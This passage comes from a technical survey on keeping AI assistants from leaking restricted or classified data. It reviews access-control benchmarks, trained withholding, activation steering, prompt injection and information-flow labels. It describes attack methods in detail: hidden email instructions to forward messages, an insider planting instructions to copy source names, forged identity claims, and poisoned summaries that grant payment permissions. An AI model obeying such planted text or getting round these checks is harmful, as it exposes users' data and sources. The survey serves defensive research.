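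*GateMem* (2026) adds changing permissions and deletion. It has 91 simulated histories, each involving about 13 people in a hospital, office, school or household. Its 2,218 test questions check whether an assistant answers people with a right to know, withholds information from others and does not reveal deleted facts. The overall score multiplies the three success rates, so an assistant that scores 90% on each gets 73% overall. No method did well on all three. Giving the model the entire history often scored best but required a lot of computation, while systems that retrieved selected memories still leaked information.

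A low leak rate can also overstate how well a system protects secrets. In *MemArena* (2026), assistants faced 5,475 requests for facts that the requester should not receive, and 4,202 ended without a leak. But in one of the systems, which the researchers examined more closely, search failed to rank the conversation containing the secret among the top ten for 76.7% of the questions. Many of the secrets were probably safe because the assistant couldn't find them, and better search would remove that protection.

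### Conversations with several participants

When several people talk to one assistant, most software combines their messages into a single "user" input, with names as ordinary text. The model has to work out who may know what. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde et al., 2026) tested this with 562 simulated workplace conversations. The assistant spoke for one employee and knew private facts about that person, such as a health condition. It had to answer a colleague's question either privately or in front of the group. In both cases, the instructions specified who should not receive the sensitive information. The table gives the percentage of answers that leaked it.

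| Model | Private reply | Group reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.0 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 53.1 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.6 | 70.4 |

Six of the seven models leaked more in a group. The small models, which are easiest for an organization to run on its own servers, did worst.

Long conversations weaken the boundary further. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 26 models guarded resources such as a salary database when simulated users asked for information, some with permission and some with false claims of authority. The privacy score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping users who had permission. GLM-5.3, an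 open-weight model, came closest to doing both, with 98.1 and 92.9, but a model that fails even 2% of the time is still a poor way to protect the names of sources.

The participant-aware rule of Bhatt and colleagues avoids the problem, because the model receives only what everyone present may read. For a set of participants P, the permitted library is the intersection of their individual ones:

D(P) = ⋂ D(u), taken over every u in P

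If the Iraq analyst and a colleague from the Asia desk share a conversation, the assistant may use general reports open to both desks but not either desk's restricted files. That way, it retrieves nothing that either of them isn't allowed to see. The same rule applies to everyone copied on an email and everyone who can open a shared document. If one of them is outside the organization, the assistant must also use a public model.

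The rule has to hold as people join and leave a conversation. If the Iraq analyst joins two Asia analysts who have been discussing a source, the model can repeat their earlier messages even if the software hides those messages from the Iraq analyst's screen. The software must therefore start a new context or remove everything the newcomer isn't allowed to read, including the assistant's earlier answers.

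Applied strictly, the rule can leave an assistant with little to tell a large group beyond general guidance. Bhatt and colleagues make an exception when the assistant only drafts a message, and let its user consent to including material that the recipient can't open. For classified information, the user's consent could serve as the need-to-know judgement, which the rules already assign to whoever holds the information, but it couldn't replace a missing clearance or compartment. The user should also approve the source document and not just the draft, because a proposed meeting on May 7 looks harmless even if the date comes from a document the recipient can't open. If someone later saves the transcript to a shared folder, everyone who can read that folder also counts as a participant.

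## Training or instructing the model to withhold

A retrieval filter either shows the model a passage or hides it, but one passage can contain both what a user needs and what that user is not allowed to know. Suppose a report says that a Chinese ship is carrying missiles to Iraq and names the source in Asia who watched the loading. The Iraq analyst needs to know about the shipment but must not learn the name, so showing the whole passage and hiding it are both wrong. A model given the passage could describe the shipment and omit the name, but the agency would then rely on the model to decide what each user learns. The agency also relies on the model to withhold secrets in its weights, because filtering documents cannot remove them.

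### The argument for relying on the model

*Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape and colleagues, 2026) argues that mixed documents are normal and that splitting millions of them into finely labelled pieces is impractical. Many organizational rules also cover types of information, such as financial projections, wherever they appear, so following them requires understanding what a sentence means. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) adds that a model can piece together a restricted fact from fragments that a filter let through.

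Need-to-know strengthens the argument, because a model, unlike a permission list, can consider whether today's question has anything to do with the analyst's work.

Researchers have tested this approach on invented companies, public databases and medical documents, but not on classified material. Their access-control benchmarks give each user a fixed role or set of permissions. None tests whether the model can judge if a request fits the user's current task, so the need-to-know argument, though plausible, is largely untested.

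### Rules in the prompt

The easiest method is to write the access rules into the model's standing instructions. *ACCESS DENIED INC* tested this with an invented company of 45,233 employees. Users could see their own data, but another employee's only if they worked in human resources or supervised that person. Each prompt contained these rules, the record in question and five other employees' records. The model had to reply with the requested fact or a fixed refusal. Seven models each answered 10,500 questions.

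Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, repeated the test with newer models and a new set of invented employees. The table gives the percentage of correct replies, and its last rows show three of the newer models. The final column covers requests that claimed a false identity by imitating the format of the instructions.

| Model | Authorized requests | Unauthorized requests | False identity claims |
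|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 95.5 | 65.5 | 49.9 |
| GPT-4o | 83.9 | 57.6 | 44.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.3 | 34.6 | 50.7 |
| Phi-4 14B | 84.3 | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 94.6 | 34.5 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.5 | 24.1 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.1 | 10.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 98.8 | 50.6 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 97.2 | 29.4 | 0.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.4 | 17.0 | 6.7 |

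Llama 3.3 did very well on authorized requests because it disclosed almost all the data to almost every requester, authorized or not. Some incorrect replies to unauthorized requests were not leaks. GPT-4o mini, for example, often invented a fact or broke the required format. Most of the models still often disclosed restricted data, although the rules were simple and the records neatly organized.

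These are mostly small or older models, but leading models have the problem too. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the leading models committed more privacy violations as conversations went on.

Written rules can also fail when a model uses tools. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gave agents policies of varying strictness and checked whether the agents copied protected fields into tool calls. They did in 60 of 120 sessions, and every model configuration leaked at least once. Sessions that leaked exposed an average of 3.25 of the four profile fields. Stricter policies steadily reduced leaks by the DeepSeek configurations but not by the Claude ones, though six sessions per policy are too few for a reliable comparison.

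The standing instructions are also a poor place to store the secret itself. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), which drew on a catalog of 363 models, found that about eight in ten models leaked secrets stored there.

### A second model as checker

A developer can have one model prepare an answer or action and another decide whether the user may have it. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, compared this with a single model doing both jobs. They defined four roles for each database in two public collections, Spider and BIRD. The roles ranged from full access, through access to some tables or some columns, to almost none. The single model saw a question and the user's permissions, and had to write a database query or refuse. In the two-step version, the first model wrote a query without seeing the permissions, and the second checked that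 query against the permissions.

They scored access decisions by F1, which falls when access is wrongly granted or wrongly denied and equals 1 when every decision is correct. With no worked examples in the prompt, the four models scored between 0.60 and 0.83 on Spider alone, and 0.87 or 0.88 with a checker. On BIRD, which has more complex databases, the range rose from 0.55–0.76 to 0.82–0.85 with a checker.

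The checker's task is easier because a finished query lists the tables and columns it uses. The checker also receives the query instead of the user's question, so a persuasive user has less room to influence it. It can also block the forbidden queries that smaller models sometimes produced after writing "Access Denied".

Long permission lists made the checker much less reliable. In BIRD, it wrongly approved 5.5% of forbidden requests when the policy averaged about 2,700 characters and 33.0% when it averaged about 22,700. A large agency's permissions could easily be longer than that.

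Klisura and colleagues used an ordinary program to produce the correct answers for their test by comparing tables and columns with the role's permissions. An agency could check database queries with such a program instead of a model. A model is more useful for checking prose, where no such program exists, but Klisura and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to summaries and reports.

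They also tried OrgAccess, a benchmark in which a model decides whether to grant a request fully, grant it partly or reject it. GPT-4o mini's F1 for partial grants was at most 0.05 on its own and 0.17 with a second step that checked its reasoning. GPT-4o mini is a small model, but it handled partial grants worst of the three decisions, and sharing the report on the missile shipment requires partial release.

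### Fine-tuning on answers for each role

Developers can also train a model on examples that pair a role and a request with the right answer or a refusal. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) did this for organizations with 20 roles, using 6,000 examples for each version of the data. They trained some models only to grant or deny requests and others to write the answer. In both cases, software placed the user's role before the request.

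Llama 3.1 8B, trained only to grant or deny requests, was the most accurate model on data from invented organizations. It granted 25.2% of forbidden requests and denied 2.0% of legitimate ones. When the same model wrote its own answers, the rates were 31.2% and 5.3%. The share of forbidden requests granted varied widely between training runs and organizations.

The grant-or-deny model rejected 99.8% of requests from roles that did not exist in the organization, but only 74.8% of those from real roles without the necessary access. The second rate matters more for need-to-know, because strangers can't log in to a classified network and the hard cases all involve colleagues. Almheiri and colleagues also did not address how to add or change roles after training, which matters because analysts often change assignments.

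Fazlija and colleagues fine-tuned a compressed version of Qwen3 8B on 30,897 correct replies from the earlier study. The tuned model handled 56.7% of unauthorized requests correctly, up from 14.5%, and 33.9% of false identity claims, up from 0.9%. It answered supervisors who were entitled to the data slightly less often, and its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a general reasoning test, fell from 76.9% to 67.6%. The researchers consider these losses reasonable where security comes first, but they are harder to accept when the model still fails on more than four in ten unauthorized requests.

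Srivastav and colleagues train a model to vary the detail of its answer instead of choosing between an answer and a refusal. An analyst who asks about quarterly performance might get revenue trends, while an executive would also get profit targets and merger plans. During training, another model scores each answer for sensitivity and detail, and penalizes restricted facts even if the answer paraphrases or rounds them. On invented company records and a set of clinical notes, 53% to 90% of the trained models' answers were appropriate to the user's role, compared with 7% to 51% for other methods.

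The remainder were not all leaks, because an answer could also fail by saying too little. However, the scoring system reflects a business's priorities. One main component rewards authorized content more heavily than it penalizes unauthorized content, and executives' answers lose points if they contain fewer than 12 figures, such as dates or amounts. An agency protecting the names of sources would presumably want different weights.

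### Writing out the authorization first

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, train a model to write a short access decision before every answer. The software supplies the user's permission labels, along with labels for any retrieved passages and tools. The model then writes down:

1. which permissions the request requires;
2. which permissions the user has;
3. whether the second set covers the first.

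The language model should answer only when the user's set of labels, C(u), includes every label in the set the request requires, C(req), or C(req) ⊆ C(u). This is the compartment test from Bell and LaPadula's model, except that a language model carries it out.

Li and colleagues trained three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about science and other subjects, questions about supplied documents, and commands for a phone. The models refused nearly 100% of unauthorized requests. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they were 3 to 10 percentage points less accurate than models with ordinary fine-tuning. On the phone commands, the difference was less than one point.

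The models also resisted manipulation. Li and colleagues tried false appeals to authority, invented evidence and prompts that another model kept refining. When the user had some permissions but not the right ones, no attack succeeded more than 0.27% of the time. The smallest model did worse against users with no permissions, answering up to 9.1% of their requests.

This is the best result among the trained methods, but the task was fairly mechanical. In the document tests, each passage came with its label, so ordinary code could have compared the labels exactly and removed the forbidden passages before the model read them. The method also refuses the whole request if the user lacks any required label, so it would not help with the missile report. The method makes more sense for knowledge stored in the model's weights, where the model has to work out which subject a question belongs to.

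The written decision controls the answer. When Li and colleagues inserted a false finding that a legitimate user lacked permission, refusals rose from 0% to 100%. They did not report a test of inserting a false approval. If that has an equally strong effect, an attacker who gets one into the written decision could obtain the answer. The software should also hide the written decision from users, because it may name compartments that they do not know exist.

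### Shifting the model's activations

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. The same question produces different activations depending on the permissions stated in the prompt. Some researchers try to control what the model discloses by changing these numbers directly while it runs.

AAAC, the method in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, needs no training. It first averages the activations from sample questions under each permission, which gives one reference point per permission. When a user asks a question, the software measures how far the model's activations are from that user's reference point. If they are close, it leaves them alone, and if they are very far away, it refuses the request. In between, it changes the activation h at selected layers to

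h′ = h + α(c₁ − h) − β Σ(c₂ − h)

Here c₁ is the reference point for the user's permission, and the sum covers the reference points c₂ for every permission the user lacks. The numbers α and β set how strongly the software pulls toward c₁ and pushes away from the c₂ points.

On 11,000 questions about an invented company with five departments, AAAC reduced the violation rate to between 0.5% and 0.9%, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% for a policy in the prompt. This measure counts words that belong to other departments, so it would miss a paraphrase. Even models with no policy had violation rates below 5%. The impersonation tests are more informative. Users who pretended to have another role succeeded 28% to 31% of the time against the policy in the prompt and 8% to 10% against AAAC.

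*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learns from examples how to adjust a model's activations. In a model whose activations contain 3,584 numbers, the researchers found that 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation that permissions caused. PERMIT changes activations only along a small set of such directions, which should disturb the rest of the answer less.

Sun and colleagues tested PERMIT on medical documents with four roles and four levels of access. With Llama 3.1 8B, 9.0% of answers leaked restricted information under a written policy, and none did under PERMIT's better version. With Qwen2.5 7B, the leak rate fell from 42.2% to 2.5%. Answers also kept most of the information they were supposed to contain. A weak adjustment leaves some leaks, while a strong one also removes permitted facts. When users pretended to be administrators, Llama with PERMIT leaked restricted information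 in 1.0% of cases. Sun and colleagues say PERMIT offers no formal guarantee and should strengthen existing access controls, not replace them.

### Error rates at scale

Even small error rates add up quickly in a large organization. Suppose a hypothetical assistant receives one million requests a day, and 1% of them, or 10,000, involve data that the user may not see. A model that correctly withholds the data 99% of the time would still make 100 unauthorized disclosures a day. If it also wrongly refused 1% of the other 990,000 requests, it would block 9,900 legitimate requests a day.

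At the 25.2% rate that Almheiri and colleagues measured, there would be about 2,500 disclosures a day. Even a perfect test score gives limited reassurance. One of Li and colleagues' test sets had 732 questions, and a model that leaks on none of them may still have a true leak rate of about 0.4%, or about 40 disclosures a day.

These calculations treat requests as independent, but a determined user can keep rewording the same request. If each rewording has a separate 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one disclosure.

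Fazlija and colleagues looked for mathematical limits on such leaks. They measure an attacker's advantage over random guessing on a scale from 0 to 1. If the secret has G possible values, and someone who knows only the public facts can guess it correctly with average probability p, the advantage can always reach at least

(p − 1/G) / (1 − 1/G)

For example, if a source must be in one of four cities and public information lets an observer pick the right one 70% of the time, the advantage is 0.6 before the assistant says anything, and no training can remove it.

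They also derive an upper limit from differential privacy, but that method protects training data. The limit does not seem to cover a document in the context, which a model could copy into its answer.

Training a model to withhold information is more useful as a second layer of protection. *ACCESS DENIED INC* recommends combining it with authentication and established access controls. An agency could first filter out everything outside a user's clearance and compartments, then let the model withhold details that seem irrelevant to the user's task. If the model made a mistake, it would reveal something the user was formally cleared to read, which would still breach need-to-know but usually less seriously.

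### False identities and revealing refusals

Every method here depends on knowing who is asking. In the *ACCESS DENIED INC* tests, users could often obtain a record by claiming to be its owner, because the model had only text to judge by. Srivastav and colleagues and AAAC both assume that other software has established the user's identity and role. That removes the simplest lie, but the model still reads the official role and the user's claims as parts of the same text. Almheiri and colleagues added phrases such as "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this" to forbidden requests. A model without special training resisted about 70% of them, and one trained on similar examples resisted 87%. Hostile instructions can also arrive inside documents the model reads.

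Verifying a user's identity does not establish why they want the information. If an Iraq analyst says that the Asia desk has borrowed them for two weeks, a human colleague can call the desk to check. An assistant would need access to an up-to-date record of assignments, and software could check that record without relying on the model's judgement.

Withholding can itself give information away. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and had them write stories. A guesser read each story and chose between two words, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The guesser was right 78.1% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 70.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 seemed to do better, at 41.9%.

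The researchers then told the models to avoid anything associated with the word. The guesser's accuracy fell to 25.0% for Opus 4.6 and 8.8% for GPT-5.4. Such low scores are also a leak, because the models were steering away from the secret, and a guesser who reversed every choice would have been right 91.2% of the time for GPT-5.4. In a more realistic case, an assistant might discuss every city in a region except the one where the agency has a source.

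A fixed refusal reveals less than a cover story, but it hides where the agency has sources only if the assistant refuses questions about sources in every city, including cities where there are none. The assistant could instead answer as if the restricted report did not exist. That hides the source, but the analyst may conclude that the agency has nobody there and plan accordingly.

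## Prompt injection and restricted data

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the assistant will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. The attacker can obtain a secret this way without ever logging in. Training a model to refuse unauthorized users doesn't address this, because the assistant is working for a user who is authorized to see the secret.

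### Why models confuse data with instructions

A model processes everything in its context the same way, whether from the user or from a document. Developers can mark where a document begins and ends, but the marks are just more tokens. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts this with older technology, which has protections that language models lack. A processor can mark part of its memory as data, so nothing stored there runs as a program. A database can receive a query separately from the values a user typed in, so no value can alter the query.

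Developers train models to give a user's message priority over a document's text, but this training creates only a tendency. Research cited in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to models that identify the speaker by how a passage sounds, regardless of its label.

A model can't ignore every instruction in a document, because users ask assistants to follow the steps in a manual or make the changes a colleague requested by email, and the descriptions of an agent's tools are also instructions. The model therefore has to choose which instructions to follow, and attackers write text to influence that choice. Persistent attackers have repeatedly got past both markers placed around documents and software that looks for planted instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always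 get past defenses that rely on a model to separate instructions from data.

### Borrowing a cleared user's access

Prompt injection also makes the assistant a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In the standard example, from 1988, a compiler had permission to write to a file of billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to send its output to that file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

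In prompt injection, an attacker without clearance plants instructions that the assistant can carry out with the access of the cleared user it serves. If each database applies the user's permissions instead of the assistant's, users can't exceed their own access, but an attacker can still use that access through the assistant. For example, if an Asia analyst may read every report on sources in the region, a planted instruction can make the assistant open any of them, and the database will record only that an authorized user opened an authorized file.

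To steal data this way, an attacker needs three conditions:

1. The assistant can reach restricted data.
2. Its context contains text that the attacker wrote or altered.
3. It can send or save information somewhere the attacker can get it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests of its Claude Fable 5.1 model, gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. If the recipient asks an agent to summarize their inbox, the agent reads the instruction and may carry it out. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing which of them use such an agent.

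Removing any one of the conditions prevents the data theft, even if the model follows the planted instruction. The attacker might still distort an answer or delete files.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyzes a flaw in the ChatGPT app for Mac computers that met all three conditions. Text planted in an untrusted document or website could get into the app's long-term memory. This put everything in the user's later conversations at risk, including conversations unrelated to the document or website. The analysis suggests preventing outside text from changing the memory and limiting the servers the app can contact to those the user's task requires.

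### Untrusted text on a classified network

Caballero and Jenkins, of the Air Force Institute of Technology, warned in *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) that the relevance of prompt injection "increases dramatically" once a model has access to classified information. Isolating the network removes the most obvious way to leak data, since an assistant with no Internet connection can't send a file to a foreign server.

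Network isolation offers less protection against untrusted text. Intelligence agencies bring documents written by adversaries onto their networks, including foreign reports, intercepted messages and captured files. They also receive reports from partner governments whose sources may be unreliable. An adversary who suspects that an agency is reading its messages could include instructions to the agency's assistant in some of them.

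Restricted data may also leak through channels inside the network. An assistant might put a source's name in a report for another user, save it to a shared folder, or include it in a summary that someone later transfers to a network with a lower classification. A foreign attacker would then need an accomplice or a careless release to get the name. But need-to-know is violated as soon as an unauthorized colleague reads it, even if it never leaves the building.

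The attacker could also be a colleague. An Iraq analyst who wanted the names of sources in Asia could plant an instruction in a report that the Asia desk's assistant was likely to read, telling it to save the names to a folder open to both desks. The analyst would need no outside connection and would never have to ask the assistant for the names directly.

There seems to be no public account of such an attack on a classified network, so its chance of success there is unknown. Agencies can reduce the danger by dividing up the work. For example, an assistant that translates intercepted messages doesn't need access to the source files. The danger is harder to avoid when an analyst wants to compare an intercepted message with those files, because the task puts restricted data and untrusted text in the same context.

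### Success rates on fixed attacks

The best public measurements come from tests on commercial products. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model failed at least some of the time, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked on 21 of the 41 target behaviors and on models from several companies, so an attacker doesn't have to start over with each new model.

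Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, has held further rounds and turned successful attacks into a benchmark. Reflection, one of the companies that agreed to supply models to the Pentagon's classified networks, reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the scenarios include theft of private data, data destruction and unintended payments. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The figures come from Anthropic and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

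| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The comparison between companies is rough. Anthropic reports results on 1,804 attacks and OpenAI on 1,810. Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, but the Claude models without their specific protections against prompt injection. Both system cards date from September 2026, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 by November, when *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed that model's card.

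The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on the number of attempts. With a single attempt, the rate for Fable 5.1 was 0.1%. VentureBeat describes a test of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

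Newer models have improved on other tests too. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where planted posts encouraged them to disclose private information, among other things. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts in 52% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in none. On OpenAI's internal test of instructions planted in outside content, the share of attacks the models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. GPT-6 Sol, from the same new family, did less well. About one in every 35 attacks on it succeeded, according to the figure in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

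### What happens when the attacker adapts

A fixed benchmark contains attacks that worked on earlier models, and developers can train new models to resist similar ones, but a real attacker can change an attack that fails. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It also uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns from its attempts.

Claude Opus 5 was tested against two versions of the Shade attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each scenario. The first version succeeded in 2.7% of attempts, and at least once in 27 scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.9% of attempts, and at least once in all 40 scenarios. A low success rate may therefore be due to a weak attacker as much as to a robust model.

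The next table shows the stronger attacker's results against four models, all using extended reasoning. Anthropic's probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like a planted instruction.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
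| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

The probes stopped most of the attacks on Fable 5.1 that would otherwise have succeeded, but they kept only two more scenarios from being broken, because an attacker with 200 attempts needs only one to succeed.

Fable 5.1's results also depend on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers requests that Anthropic's safety filters flag as possible cybersecurity risks. About 64% of the requests in the test went to Opus 4.8. Without probes, every successful attack came through that model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but users' protection still depends on which model answers them. An agency that kept an older model as a backup would have the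 same weakness.

The attack success rate in coding was unusually high. When Fable 5.1 operated a graphical interface, Shade succeeded in only 2 of 2,800 attempts. In a separate test of web browsing, prewritten attacks succeeded in 2.6% of attempts without safeguards and in none with Anthropic's strongest protections, which also check each action before the agent takes it. These attacks did not adapt to the protections, so the result is weak evidence that the protections would stop attacks that do.

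Anthropic describes the stronger Shade test as highly permissive. Its attacker trains on the same scenarios used to test the models and gets many attempts. Real attackers usually don't know how a system is set up, and they risk detection each time they try. On an isolated network, an outsider also can't see which attempts failed. However, the Pentagon has announced which companies supply its models, so a foreign intelligence service could practice on the commercial versions. An insider could watch the results directly.

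### When a summary speaks for the user

Another defense, used by systems such as Progent, limits what the agent may do. Before any tool runs, software reads the user's request and writes a list of permitted actions, then blocks everything else. If the user only asks what a document says, the list doesn't permit sending anything, so a planted instruction to send a file fails.

Fei and colleagues found a weakness in permission checks that read the latest user message. When a long conversation nears the model's context limit, the software has a model summarize the earlier part and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. Claude Code and Codex, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, inserted this summary as a user message in all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers recorded. The permission check then treats the summary as the user's own request.

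In one experiment, a user gave an agent the landlord's bank account and asked what a notice said. An attacker had written the notice, which stated a different account as fact and contained no instructions to the agent. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When a stronger model wrote the permissions, they allowed it in 59% of cases. Permissions derived from the user's own messages never allowed it.

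The summarizing models were good at recognizing planted instructions. In another test, they marked the attacker's account as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. But they rarely marked an account that the attacker presented as ordinary data, because a genuine notice could look the same.

Fei and colleagues proved that this limit applies to any check that sees only text, without a record of who wrote each part. Let p₁ be the probability that the check approves a detail from a genuine record and p₂ the probability that it approves one from a forgery. Then

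p₁ − p₂ ≤ TV(P₁, P₂)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the probability distributions of the whole text in the two cases, and TV is the total variation distance between them. The distance is 0 if genuine and forged texts are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.1 and the check approves 95% of genuine details, it must approve at least 85% of forged ones. A better summary or a more capable checking model can't overcome this limit.

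In their solution, the agent still reads the summary, but the permission check receives every user message, unchanged and in order. The software attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives. If any message is missing, altered or out of place, the check receives nothing and permits no action. An attacker can therefore block the agent's work but can't set its permissions.

The researchers reran 40 attacked tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work. After compaction, 7 of the attacker's actions succeeded without the new check, and none succeeded with it while the agent read the summary. The check also raised the number of the user's tasks the agent completed from 9 to 13, though the agent had completed 27 before compaction. In a separate test without attacks, agents completed 41 of 60 later tasks when the software wrote new permissions for each request, but only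 7 when permissions were fixed at the first request, which is a simpler approach.

OpenAI made a related change to Codex on October 15, 2026, so that its reviewing model treats summaries as the assistant's words. When Fei and colleagues altered a saved summary to include a false user request, the earlier version approved the attacker's payment in 5 of 33 cases and the later version in none. Their own imitation of this simpler filter failed when an attacker could insert false user messages into a file the agent could write to. The cryptographic tags prevent this attack.

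The experiments involved payments, but the same kind of error could send a classified report to the wrong address. Suppose an analyst tells an assistant where to send a report on sources, and a partner's document lists a different address for the same office. A check based on a summary might allow either address, while one based on the analyst's words would allow only the address the analyst gave. If the analyst instead says to use the address in the document, the analyst's words don't specify the address, so the software has to verify who wrote the document. In either case, someone still has to establish that the recipient is allowed to read the report.

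### A lower rate with the same access

Robust training and detection make prompt injection less likely to succeed. Suppose an agency's assistants read 100 documents with planted instructions every day. At a success rate of 3%, roughly the competition's average, there would be about three successful attacks a day. At 0.1%, Fable 5.1's rate for a single attempt on the fixed benchmark, there would be one every ten days, though adaptive attackers would probably succeed more often.

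Neither defense limits how much information one successful attack can expose. If the assistant can read 40,000 reports and write to a shared folder, a single successful attack could leak any of them, even if attacks rarely succeed. To limit the loss, the agency has to restrict what the assistant can read or where it can send information, using software that works even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

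Such restrictions would also help when there is no attacker. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and the model disclosed data improperly in 4.3% of cases. Adding a policy on when to ask for the user's approval did not lower the rate, which was then 4.5%.

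## Tracking security labels through an agent's actions

A language model can only request an action, such as sending an email, and ordinary software carries it out. That software can block any request that would give restricted data to someone who isn't allowed to read it, whether the request results from a mistake, a persuasive user or a planted instruction. To do this, the software needs a record of where the data in the request came from. Information flow control provides that record by attaching a security label to each piece of data and carrying the labels along as the agent works.

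*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind developed at Microsoft.

### Labels in the agent's loop

An agent works in a loop, requesting tools and reading their results until it writes a final reply. The part that chooses the next tool is called the planner. FIDES adds four steps to the loop:

1. A wrapper around each tool labels the tool's result, either as a whole or field by field.
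2. When the result enters the context, the context's label becomes the join of its old label and the result's label.
3. Everything the model writes next, including any tool request, gets the context's label.
4. Before a tool runs, the software compares the request's label with the rule for that tool. If the request breaks the rule, the software refuses it and tells the model, which may try something else.

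The model takes no part in the labeling or the check, so an attacker who controls the model still can't skip them.

A FIDES label records who may read the data and whether the data came from a trusted source. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules for using these labels. Under the trust rule, a tool with serious consequences, such as a bank transfer, runs only if the model requested it in a trusted context, so an agent cannot transfer money after reading an email from outside. Under the reader rule, a tool may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

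The trust rule stops most prompt injection. The reader rule limits where the data can go, even when an injection influences the agent. It also applies when nobody is attacking, so it matters more for need-to-know. Neither rule covers what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools, a gap that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) addresses.

### Reader sets

The simplest confidentiality labels are "public" and "secret", but FIDES can also label data with the set of people who may read it. If R(x) is the set of readers of document x, anything derived from both x and y has the readers

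R(x, y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

Suppose A, B and C may read one report, and B, C and D may read another. A summary of both may go only to B and C. Reader sets thus identify the people who can read every document in a group. The participant-aware rule of Bhatt and colleagues does the reverse, finding the documents that everyone in a group of people can read.

Reader sets suit need-to-know because they name individuals. An agency could combine them with the lattice of levels and compartments by giving each label three parts:

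(L₁, K₁, R₁) ⊔ (L₂, K₂, R₂) = (max(L₁, L₂), K₁ ∪ K₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

A recipient would then need a high enough clearance, access to every compartment and membership in the reader set. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for single-user assistants, already uses levels, compartments and limits on release as its main policy. *APPA* (2026) pairs reader sets with levels of trust, as FIDES does, and also accommodates tools without security annotations. On a classified network, the safe choice would be to withhold an unlabeled result from everyone until someone labels it.

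### One request, step by step

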